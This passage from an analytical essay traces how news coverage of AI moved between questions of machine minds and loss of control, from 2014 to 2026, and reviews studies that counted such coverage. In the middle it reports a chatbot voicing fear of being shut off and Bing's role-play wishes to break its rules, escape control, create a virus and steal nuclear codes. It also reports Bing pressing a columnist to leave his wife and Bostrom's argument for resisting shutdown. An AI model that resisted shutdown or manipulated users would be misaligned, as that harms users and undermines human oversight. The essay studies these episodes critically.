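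A few weeks later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might follow if machines became far more capable than people. Bostrom argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and to keep people from switching it off, because both would help it reach the goal. Even a machine built only to make paperclips might therefore be dangerous. The argument does not require the machine to feel anything, so a reader could accept it without siding with either Dennett or Chalmers. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August and compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear weapons.

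Musk's best-known warning came in October, at a symposium at MIT. Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014), in *Time*, reported it as a warning about a technology that could quickly spin out of its inventors' control. The demon comes from stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control what he has summoned, and can't. The fuller quotation in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, posted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies such risks, includes his suggestion of national and perhaps international oversight. The Christian Science Monitor's headline *Will the machines take over?* and the same paper's June headline about Eugene Goostman show only that both questions were news in the same year.

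The physicist Stephen Hawking followed on 2 December. When the BBC asked about his new communication system, which used a basic form of AI, he answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He feared that it would redesign itself faster and faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, would be "superseded". BBC News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* paraphrased this as a threat from efforts to create "thinking machines". Rollo Carpenter, who had made a chatbot that scored well in Turing tests, disagreed. He told the BBC he believed people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time".

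Hawking's warning is harder to classify than Musk's. Being superseded by a rival is close to what Charles Krauthammer feared in 1997, and a coder could reasonably file the warning under human displacement or existential risk as well as under control. *Stephen Hawking*, in the London business paper City A.M., also connected the warning to the older question of whether a machine could think. It explained the threat of human extinction to readers by noting that robots were getting smarter and that a program had passed the Turing test in June, although that result was disputed.

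### The open letter and the Terminator pictures

In January 2015 about seventy researchers met for three days in San Juan, Puerto Rico, at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with risks that could wipe out humanity. The institute invited no reporters. On 11 January it published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists Horvitz, Bostrom, Hawking, Musk, Peter Norvig of Google and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind among the signatories.

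News coverage of the letter was more alarming than the letter itself, which was mild. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), on the technology site CNET, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though Statt put it decades away. BBC News ran the headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, though the signatories had made no such pledge. The institute's own notice, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), listed thirteen outlets as a sample of the coverage.

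Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused these reporters of lying. The columnist complained that CNET and the BBC had quoted nobody who worked on the letter and had recycled old remarks by Musk and Hawking, neither of whom was an AI researcher. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel and helped write the letter's companion document, told the magazine that the popular press always went for "this really extreme angle". He worried about a system reaching its goal in a way its designers hadn't expected. This is also a control problem, though a small one, and it got much less attention than the idea of a sociopathic supercomputer. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that the coverage was almost entirely about superintelligence.

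The columnist was partly wrong, though, and admitted it within days. The companion document did have a section on superintelligence. When Musk announced $10 million in research grants for the institute to distribute, the magazine added a note conceding that the article had underplayed the institute's interest in the subject. The headlines exaggerated what the letter said, but they came closer than its wording did to what worried some of the people behind it.

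Another open letter, presented by researchers at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human supervision. *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015), from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, covers 1,821 articles that the letter generated in the United States and abroad, collected by an intern at Human Rights Watch. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University complained at the conference that the press was covering little else about the event. His *Don't think of a Killer Robot* (2015) described the "whiplash inducing speed" with which the popular press had gone from calling AI a disappointment to predicting that it would take over. He thought AI researchers were partly to blame because they had mostly reacted to the debate and had helped make the danger prominent.

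Stories about weapons blur the line between those that kill the people their owners want dead and those that pick targets their owners never intended. The first kind is terrible, but only the second involves a loss of control. Reporters seldom needed to separate the two, and picture editors often illustrated both with a film robot. When diplomats discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in May 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a still from *RoboCop* under the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN", and Reuters used an image from *The Terminator*, according to Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor*. In The Irish Times' *A very serious issue lies behind the ‘killer robots’ mockery*, a columnist thought the campaigners had invited some of this with the name they chose.

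Researchers were still complaining about Terminator pictures in 2019, when a new film in the series came out and several of them told the BBC that such films misled people about the real dangers. In BBC News' *Why Terminator*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that AI was still "very far" from superintelligence and that there might be fundamental obstacles to getting there. He worried more about people abusing AI through surveillance, warfare and inequality. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook said it was unrealistic to think of machines acting beyond their creators' control. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath wanted reporters to show the cubicles of the people who build AI. The article ended with the question of whether readers would have clicked on it without its killer robot photo.

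The researchers had a point about headlines and pictures, but they were generalising from the stories that annoyed them. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* compared their private complaints about relentless negativity with academic studies of the coverage, and found that reporters were often too generous to the technology. Finding out how much of the coverage was about losing control required counting stories.

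### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz produced the longest count of how often loss of control appeared in the news. Horvitz also organised the Asilomar panel. They collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in all, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

Three paid online workers read each paragraph. They rated its relevance to AI and its attitude to the future of AI, from pessimistic to optimistic, and ticked any hopes and concerns it expressed from a list. The list included better health care, lost jobs, military uses and loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The researchers then grouped the paragraphs by article and calculated the percentage of AI articles each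 year that expressed each hope or concern.

"Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence," a study of thirty years of New York Times articles, found that coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control also rose, to more than three times its level in the 1980s. The growth in AI coverage can't explain this rise, because it is measured as a share of AI articles.

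Worry about jobs also increased sharply, and the hope that AI would make work easier became less common. Complaints that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988. Fast and Horvitz also looked for subject keywords that the newspaper attached unusually often to AI articles. These included "chess" for 1995 to 1999, and "doomsday", "empathy" and "driverless vehicles" for 2010 to 2015.

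This is the best evidence that loss of control became a bigger part of AI news before ChatGPT, because all the text came from one newspaper and the same instructions applied to paragraphs from every year. But there is less evidence than a collection of three million articles might suggest. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year and under 3% of the paragraphs. The tripling is measured against 1986 to 1989, the first four years of the series, when a few articles more or less could have changed the percentage a lot. That comparison also doesn't directly test the popular account, which is about the 1990s.

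The labels are also loose, since a paragraph counted if even one worker ticked it. In the only test of that rule, on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. If the same error rate held for loss of control, around 45 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Mistakes spread evenly over the years would not create an upward trend, but nobody has shown that they were spread evenly.

A mention of loss of control can also be sceptical. Fast and Horvitz quote the 2009 article about Asilomar as their example, but the people it covered mostly doubted that loss of control would happen. They also note that AI coverage rose sharply just after the article appeared, but they do not claim that the article caused the rise. Interest in neural networks, the technology behind deep learning, was reviving at about the same time.

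To see whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, the researchers trained software on the workers' labels and ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a large discussion site. The curve looked much the same, and when they checked 100 posts, about 80% of the labels were right. This is modest support, because the software was trained on labels of *Times* coverage and many people on Reddit discuss what they have just read in the news. Fast and Horvitz also cite polls from 2015 and 2016 that were consistent with the trend.

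The researchers' list of hopes and concerns has no category for whether a machine can think, which is still the largest gap in using their results to test for a shift. The list drew on the work of the Asilomar panel and its successor, a long-running study at Stanford University, which may be why it covers the future effects of AI instead. The results can show that worry about control grew, but not that it replaced discussion of machine minds.

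### Why other studies seem to disagree

Two other long studies seem at first to contradict this picture. In one, Cools and colleagues hand-coded 1,039 articles from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* and concluded that coverage was more dystopian from 1985 until the end of the 1990s and more focused on benefits after that.

Much of the difference probably comes from what Cools and colleagues counted as dystopian. One of their four negative frames, "Shortcoming", covers machines that don't work well enough. Their example is a 1989 article about translation programs that could manage words but not meaning, which disappointed people but didn't frighten them. Complaints about poor progress peaked in 1988 in the other study, so articles of this kind may have made the early years look dystopian. Cools and colleagues searched for automation as well as AI, which brings in stories about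 factory jobs. The 1990s coverage they classed as dystopian could have contained very little about losing control.

Garvey and Maskal's study of news from 1956 to 2018 addresses the Terminator complaint more directly. They tested the belief that negative coverage, illustrated with Terminators, caused public fear of AI. Using Google's sentiment software, they found no evidence that the coverage was negative. This is a reasonable answer to researchers who thought reporters were against them, but the software analyzed only text, so it would have missed a frightening picture above a positive article.

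Studies of AI news in the 2010s suggest that loss of control was a small part of the coverage. Chuan and colleagues coded 399 articles published in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Business was the main topic of 35% of the articles, and threats were the main topic of about 9% (34 articles). More articles mentioned a benefit of AI (53%) than a risk (48%), and the risks mentioned most often were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and threats to privacy. Reporters tended to be vague about AI running out of control or threatening human existence, and more specific about misuse, ethics and jobs.

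That study provides little evidence about its early years. Its sample grew with the coverage, so it includes only four articles from 2009 and 24 from 2015, while about two-thirds are from 2017 and 2018. The clearest change came at the end of the period, when the proportion of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8% to 27% in one year.

In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used a computer to sort 3,098 articles into fourteen clusters. The articles were published between 2010 and May 2021 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the technology outlets *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. None of the clusters is about loss of control. The largest, "Robots in Culture", has 691 articles and often uses words such as "fiction", "novel" and "story", so it could include stories about both machine minds and robot uprisings. The cluster on government and regulation grew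 from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

They also searched for four risks: data bias, surveillance, cybercrime and misinformation. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one. Data bias, such as a hiring program that discriminates against women, came up in 931 articles and surveillance in 756. The researchers did not search for loss of control, so their results can't show whether bias had overtaken it as the main worry about AI.

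The broadest study is *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The researchers searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources, published from 2012 to 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for phrases associated with four frames. "Competition" presents AI as a race, usually between countries or companies. "Killer Robots" covers autonomous weapons, "World Without Work" covers machines that replace workers, and "Economic Gold Rush" covers the wealth that AI might create.

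| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year its share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 0.2% | 2015 |

The Killer Robots row is the closest thing to a measure of worry about control in these years, because its search terms included "human control", "threat to humanity" and "existential risk" as well as terms from weapons law. The frame was almost as common as Competition in 2015 but the rarest of the four by 2020. Fast and Horvitz's data end in 2016, so this row is also the best hint about later years. Worry about control may have peaked as a share of AI news around 2015 and then declined, well before the chatbots of 2022.

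This is only a hint, because the row combines weapons with loss of control, and the two letters of 2015 were about different things. The shares are also hard to interpret because the source with the most framed articles was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. An increase in company announcements would lower the share of every alarming theme. More than 95% of the AI articles had none of the four frames, and many were financial reporting.

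Although the Killer Robots frame's share of coverage had shrunk by 2020, Imbrie and colleagues found 96 articles using it that year, well above the average of 53 a year for the whole period.

*The New York Times* published 121 of the 480 Killer Robots articles, far more than any other source. *Forbes* published 43, and PR Newswire published 27, compared with 380 on Competition. The thirty-year count used only the *Times*, which covered dangerous machines unusually often. The count therefore probably overstates how common the theme was in American news generally, though the direction of the trend could still be right.

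### AlphaGo

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in Seoul. Google had bought the program's developer, DeepMind, two years before. The setting resembled that of Deep Blue's match with Kasparov, and Musk and Hawking had given their warnings little more than a year earlier. If worry about control had come to dominate AI news, it would probably have appeared in coverage of this match.

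*Deep new* (Bory, 2019) used newspapers, magazines, live broadcasts and documentaries to compare how companies and the media presented Deep Blue's 1997 chess match and AlphaGo's 2016 Go match. In 1997, IBM and the broadcasters told a story of conflict between humanity and an obscure machine that seemed to play like a person. In 2016, DeepMind and the media emphasized cooperation, presenting AlphaGo as transparent software that played unlike a human and that people could learn from. Bory stresses that both companies used the spectacle to sell a new kind of AI, and that appeals to beauty and trust can help people accept such systems in everyday life.

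This contrast may be overstated. Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018), a blog post on the same two matches, puts more weight on what had stayed the same. In 1997 Krauthammer was frightened because Deep Blue had played "Creatively. Humanly." In 2016 Cade Metz of *Wired* wrote under the headline "The AI Behind AlphaGo Can Teach Us About Being Human". The fear had gone, but both writers used the machine to think about what makes people human. Krašovec's *The AI effect today* (2025) uses responses to AlphaGo as examples of a consensus among critical scholars that deep learning isn't intelligent. Hubert Dreyfus had told television viewers roughly the same thing about Deep Blue.

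DeepMind's founders had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter fourteen months before the match. They had their own reasons to think about control, but in Seoul their company promoted a story about partnership.

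## 2022 and 2023: From a chatbot's feelings to the risk of extinction

On 11 June 2022 *The Washington Post* published a story about an engineer who believed that a computer program was a person. On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that named AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Several other big AI stories appeared between those dates, and one of them, about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, raised both the question of whether AI has a mind and the question of whether people can control it.

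### The engineer and the chatbot

Blake Lemoine was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. LaMDA, the company's system for making chatbots, was a large language model, which is software that learns to predict the next word by processing huge amounts of text. According to Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, Lemoine began typing to LaMDA in autumn 2021 to check whether it would produce hate speech. When it produced text about its own rights and personhood, he pursued the subject. In April 2022 he sent executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" Google looked into his claim and dismissed it. In June, after he had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and talked to a representative of a congressional committee, the company put him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy.

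Lemoine said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. Tiku tried her own experiment by asking LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it replied that it was "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that it had said what she wanted to hear, because she had treated it like a robot. He may well have been right, but a program that gives people the answers they seem to want would have done the same for him, which undermines his evidence. The long transcript he released, Lemoine's *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), combines several sessions. He and a collaborator edited some of their own questions, but none of the replies.

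Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that AI researchers could agree that Lemoine was wrong, if on nothing else. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the *Post* that machines could now generate words mindlessly, but "we haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind behind them". Experts were less united about the future. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the two Google executives who had rejected Lemoine's claim, argued in *The Economist* the same week that neural networks were advancing toward consciousness.

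Other outlets also treated the story as one about machine minds. Axios' headline, *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022), is typical. Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) opens with the question "Can artificial intelligence come alive?", similar to the one on *Time*'s cover in 1996.

In the transcript, Lemoine asked LaMDA what it was afraid of, and the reply described "a very deep fear of being turned off", which would be "exactly like death". This exchange could have led to a story about control, since Nick Bostrom had warned in 2014 of machines that resist being switched off. Tiku's article treated it only as bearing on whether LaMDA had feelings, and nobody she quoted asked whether such a program might resist its owners. She came closest to the question of control when she described Lemoine's safety tests. Google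 did not want LaMDA to be able to take on the personality of a murderer, and the most Lemoine could get it to produce was an actor who had played one on television.

People in the article did raise other dangers. Google's own researchers had warned in January that users might confide in chatbots that imitate people, and that someone could use such programs to spread misinformation in another person's style. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's work on AI ethics, worried about how the illusion of a mind would affect people now that it was so convincing.

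### "I want to be alive"

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and it had more than a million users within days. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, measured news coverage of the chatbot with a database of online news and the Internet Archive's television recordings. CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* reports that online coverage did not take off until about two months after the launch. By then BuzzFeed had announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft was adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google had announced a rival called Bard. Television stations began to run stories about chatbots almost daily around the same time.

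Business channels covered ChatGPT more than cable news channels did, and CNBC covered it most. Among the cable news channels, CNN and Fox News gave it more time than MSNBC, and both ran items on schools and jobs. One Fox host called the program a "woke superweapon". Six months after the launch, chatbots were getting about as much online coverage as Bitcoin had in 2021, when its price peaked. These figures measure the volume of coverage, not its content, but CNBC's lead suggests that much of the television coverage was about business.

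Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and let a small group of testers use it. One tester, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, chatted with it for two hours on the evening of 14 February. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), he described a program that called itself Sydney, told him it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The newspaper also published the whole transcript, under a headline that quoted the chatbot, "I Want to Be Alive".

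The headline quoted a line from a role-play that Roose had set up, but left out that the line was hypothetical. Early in the conversation, Roose asked the chatbot how it felt about its rules, and it replied that it felt good about them and wouldn't change any. He then explained the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds the impulses they repress. He suggested that the chatbot's shadow self might wish to change its rules, and asked for an answer "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot asked him to remember that "this is not the real me", then described what a shadow self would feel if it had one. That self would be tired of being controlled by the Bing team, and would want to break its rules, escape the chatbox, and be free, powerful and alive.

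The Bing story linked the question of machine minds to the question of control because the chatbot's list of wishes included both being alive and breaking the rules. The wish to be alive resembled LaMDA's reported fear of death. Readers who took both wishes at face value would conclude that Bing had feelings and might not do as it was told. Pringle (2023), in *'I want to be alive'*, paired these ideas in a *Fortune* headline about Bing telling users it loved them and wanted to "escape the chatbox".

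Roose knew that the chatbot was not sentient, and he had rolled his eyes at Lemoine the year before. He thought the program might have been borrowing from science fiction, or that his own questions might have pushed it toward strange answers. He had believed the biggest problem with such programs was that they got facts wrong, but the conversation made him fear that they would learn to talk people into harmful acts, and might eventually become able to carry out dangerous acts of their own.

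The transcript is poor evidence that Bing wanted anything, and Roose pointed out that it could talk about hacking but not do it. It is better evidence of a smaller problem, which is that Microsoft did not fully control the chatbot. When Roose asked what the shadow self would do if it could take any action, the chatbot wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, and Microsoft's safety filter seems to have removed the message only after it had appeared. The chatbot also kept declaring its love when he changed the subject, even after it had helped him choose a rake. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said he didn't know why it had done this, and that the company might limit the length of conversations. Bing was doing things that Microsoft neither intended nor understood, a control problem much like the undramatic ones that Bart Selman had wanted reporters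 to cover in 2015.

Other testers had similar experiences. NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reported that Bing had compared Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. O'Brien, too, knew that the chatbot couldn't think or feel but found the exchange deeply unsettling. By 18 February, Mollman (2023) was reporting in *Fortune* that Microsoft and OpenAI were trying to reassure the public.

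LaMDA and Bing produced similar sentences only eight months apart, but most reporters read LaMDA's as a claim about a mind, while many read Bing's as a sign of trouble. One likely reason is that LaMDA was an internal project and the news was what one employee believed about it, whereas Bing was a product Microsoft planned to release widely, and some of the people it insulted were reporters.

### A letter, a resignation and a sentence

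In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter on "robust and beneficial" AI, published another letter, signed by AI researchers and company heads, calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful language models. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, and whether they should automate all the jobs, develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, and risk "loss of control of our civilization". The letter presented these minds as competitors and didn't discuss whether they would feel anything.

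After the letter, much media attention turned to long-term risk and human extinction, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024). It cites columns in *The New York Times* by Ezra Klein and by Yuval Noah Harari. But Klein's column appeared on 12 March, ten days before the date on the letter, so the discussion had already begun. On 29 March *Time* published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI for two decades. He thought a pause was not enough and wanted AI development shut down.

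The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied through the DAIR Institute, which she had founded after leaving Google. They wanted people to focus on harms that AI was already causing. Two of the co-authors, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, had warned *Post* readers in 2022 against seeing a mind in LaMDA. Both women thought that talk of sentient chatbots misled the public, and that talk of runaway superintelligence drew attention away from bias, labour conditions and the companies responsible.

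On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks had helped make deep learning possible, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. His most immediate fears were that false pictures and text would flood the internet and that AI would upset the job market. His less immediate fears included a threat to humanity from systems that learn unexpected behaviour.

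Some headlines led with the risk of extinction. CJR opened its article with six headlines as examples of hyperbolic coverage, and the one about Hinton was that AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it. Three others were about whether ChatGPT could replace people or do their work, and the remaining two were about Bing. Six headlines chosen for their exaggeration are not a representative sample, but they are a reminder that jobs also caused much alarm.

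On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, and so did Yoshua Bengio, who in 2019 had thought superintelligence was very far off.

The 2015 open letter was mild, and headlines exaggerated it. In 2023 reporters did not have to exaggerate, because the statement itself used the word "extinction" and people who were building the technology had signed it. But the statement does not mention loss of control, and terrorists could also cause extinction by using an obedient AI system to design a pathogen. A coder would readily classify the statement as existential risk, but would have to check what each signatory said elsewhere to know whether they were worried about losing control of AI.

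### Before and after ChatGPT

These stories were prominent, but they may have been a small part of all AI news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) provides the most useful count for these months. It covers 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, eight in the United States, five in Britain and five in India. The articles run from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023. That period includes every event described above but divides them awkwardly, with LaMDA in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and everything from Bing to the extinction statement in the six months after.

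The researchers used frame semantics, a method from linguistics in which a frame is a type of situation with set roles. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for example, the software labels "warning" as the situation and "artists" as the speaker. It found about 420,000 such situations in the 49,120 sentences that mention AI. The researchers picked out the frames that involve danger and the sentences in which AI itself is the thinker or speaker. Two people then read samples of each.

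| Measure | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Share of AI articles with danger language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Share of sampled danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger (two coders) | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |
| Share of AI articles that mention artificial general intelligence | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |
| Share of AI sentences that cast AI as a thinker or speaker | 3.2% | 2.3% |

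The study's abstract says that attention rose tenfold, but the monthly averages rose a little more than sixfold. Some of that increase may be because the researchers found the articles through Google searches, which may favour recent pages.

The coverage focused more on danger after ChatGPT. The share of language about warnings tripled, and the coders found AI described as the source of a danger about twice as often. Before ChatGPT, sentences about danger were often about a problem that AI might help solve.

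It is less clear that the new danger was loss of control. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the change to specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. The rest came from vague references to "AI risks" or threats from AI in general, which roughly doubled. On the coders' figures, they account for about half of the increase by one count and two-fifths by the other. Some of the writers may have had loss of control in mind, but they didn't say so.

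The study's closest measure of talk about very powerful AI is the number of articles that mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. That number rose from 15 to 100, but the share of AI articles that mention AGI barely changed.

The figures for humanlike language are harder to interpret. Sentences that cast AI as a thinker or speaker rose from 190 to 1,011, but their share fell. More than a fifth of the earlier ones came from a single fad, in which image generators showed "what AI thinks" a celebrity would look like in old age. Without those sentences in either period, the share fell less, from about 2.5% to 2.2% by the coders' counts. The kind of language changed more. Writers had often described AI as thinking or learning, but after ChatGPT they more often described it as speaking, in phrases such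 as "AI said".

None of this directly measures whether reporters thought AI had a mind. A reporter who writes that "AI said" something is usually describing text on a screen, not claiming that a machine can mean what it says. The two coders also gave the same label to only 65% of the earlier sentences and under 60% of the later ones, and the one trained in social science saw humanlike traits more readily than the one trained in computing. The sample excludes *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, which published the original LaMDA and Bing stories, because it was limited to sites that were free to read.

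Anthis and colleagues had far more material: 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to June 2024, 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, and 57 interviews with people who work in AI. Using software, they found a theme of humanlikeness in the newspapers and a theme of existential risk on Twitter. Their chart of themes over time covers only Twitter, where the data end on 20 April 2023, before Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. So it can't show whether one theme overtook the other in the press.

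The themes also mix different subjects. The words closest to humanlikeness include "lifelike", "avatar", "boyfriend" and "klara". The last is probably the robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, so some of the theme may come from book reviews. The words closest to a newspaper theme that the researchers labelled "X-risk Campaigns" include both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", two subjects that reporters had been mixing since 2015.

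The interviews are more helpful because they show how people connected the two questions. One of the researchers conducted 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part both times. A participant given the pseudonym Raymond mocked the plan of inventing something smarter and more powerful than people and then enslaving it. In 2023 he was willing to call the new systems early "proto-entities", and he predicted conflict between people and digital minds. Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory, thought that such systems probably had no inner life and no overarching goal. Both men assumed that having a mind and having goals go together, whereas Bostrom had treated them as separate, as had Roose after his troubling conversation with Bing.

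When the interviewees talked about the harms of AI, many mentioned racial bias, energy use or the power of large companies. Sergio, a software engineer, said in 2023 that he "switch[ed] off completely" whenever somebody used a word like "catastrophic". The interviewees were volunteers recruited through LinkedIn, so their answers can't show how common these views were.

### Outside the English-language press

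Most of this evidence is in English, and most of the main figures worked for American companies or universities, so fear of extinction could have been an Anglo-American story that newspapers elsewhere mentioned only in passing.

A comparison of newspapers in three countries suggests that it spread internationally. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The researchers also found that journalists at all three presented AI as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. Magalhães thought this served the large technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to resist the technology altogether. The university's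 summary gives no counts, so the comparisons with nuclear weapons might have been regular or only occasional.

A later study of English and Spanish news, *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026), found six main narratives: "AI versus human", the spread of AI into everyday life, technology as a business, surveillance, the politics of data, and a society organised around data.

Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three academics divided up the 74 and recorded whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk (a concrete problem such as biased facial recognition), a long-term risk (a hypothetical or existential one) or no risk. They put 32 articles under no risk, 31 under short-term risk and 11 under long-term risk.

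All three groups grew after ChatGPT's release, but short-term risk grew the most and long-term risk only modestly. Some articles still discussed machine minds, including ones the coders labelled as ethics that argued AI could never have a moral compass or become conscious.

The Swedish debate about extinction began before the pause letter. On 18 February 2023, two days after Roose's column appeared, *Göteborgs-Posten* published an article accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published another, titled "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems" in translation. The computer scientist Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the second article, later worked on the study, and a colleague coded that article in her place.

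Counts this small depend heavily on who happens to write to the newspapers. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles, and campaign groups and other non-profits wrote 10, but none of these was about long-term risk. Computer scientists didn't write about long-term risk either, and most of their articles were about short-term risk. The eleven articles about long-term risk came mainly from academics in mathematics, economics and philosophy, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

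## 2024 to December 2026: Incidents, superintelligence and renewed talk of AI consciousness

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release, the pause letter and the extinction statement. About one in fourteen articles on the harms of AI mentioned an existential risk. Existential risk still ranked fifth of six categories, far behind worries about jobs, elections, privacy and bias.

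### How much of the news was about control

| Category of risk | Examples | Share of articles on AI harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception in elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, bias, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, mental health, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, abusive messages | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
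| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

The percentages are shares of the 16,312 articles that reported harm, and the rows add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find these articles among 42,853 AI articles available without a subscription, summarise each harm and sort the summaries into categories. It identified 47,731 harms. Existential risk appeared in under 3% of all the AI articles the researchers collected.

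The existential category is a reasonable stand-in for the control question, because in practice it included loss of control and AI acting against human interests as well as extinction. It misses some cases, such as a warning about losing control of a financial system too complex for anyone to understand, which the researchers classified as a societal risk.

The ranking also covers only half of the study's twelve categories. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o's labels matched theirs too poorly in the other six categories, so the researchers left those results out. One of the six was system failures, which might have included stories about machines that didn't do as they were told. Even in the categories they kept, the researchers accepted many false positives to miss fewer real cases.

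Existential risk ranked higher in a smaller British study. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, examined 240 articles with generative AI in the headline or opening, and found that misinformation and the threat to human existence were the two main concerns. Both results could be right, because the studies cover different periods. The British articles run from 13 March to the end of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement were news. The larger study averages over almost three years, including eleven months before ChatGPT. Coverage of existential risk may therefore have peaked in 2023, much as coverage of "killer robots" seems to have peaked in 2015.

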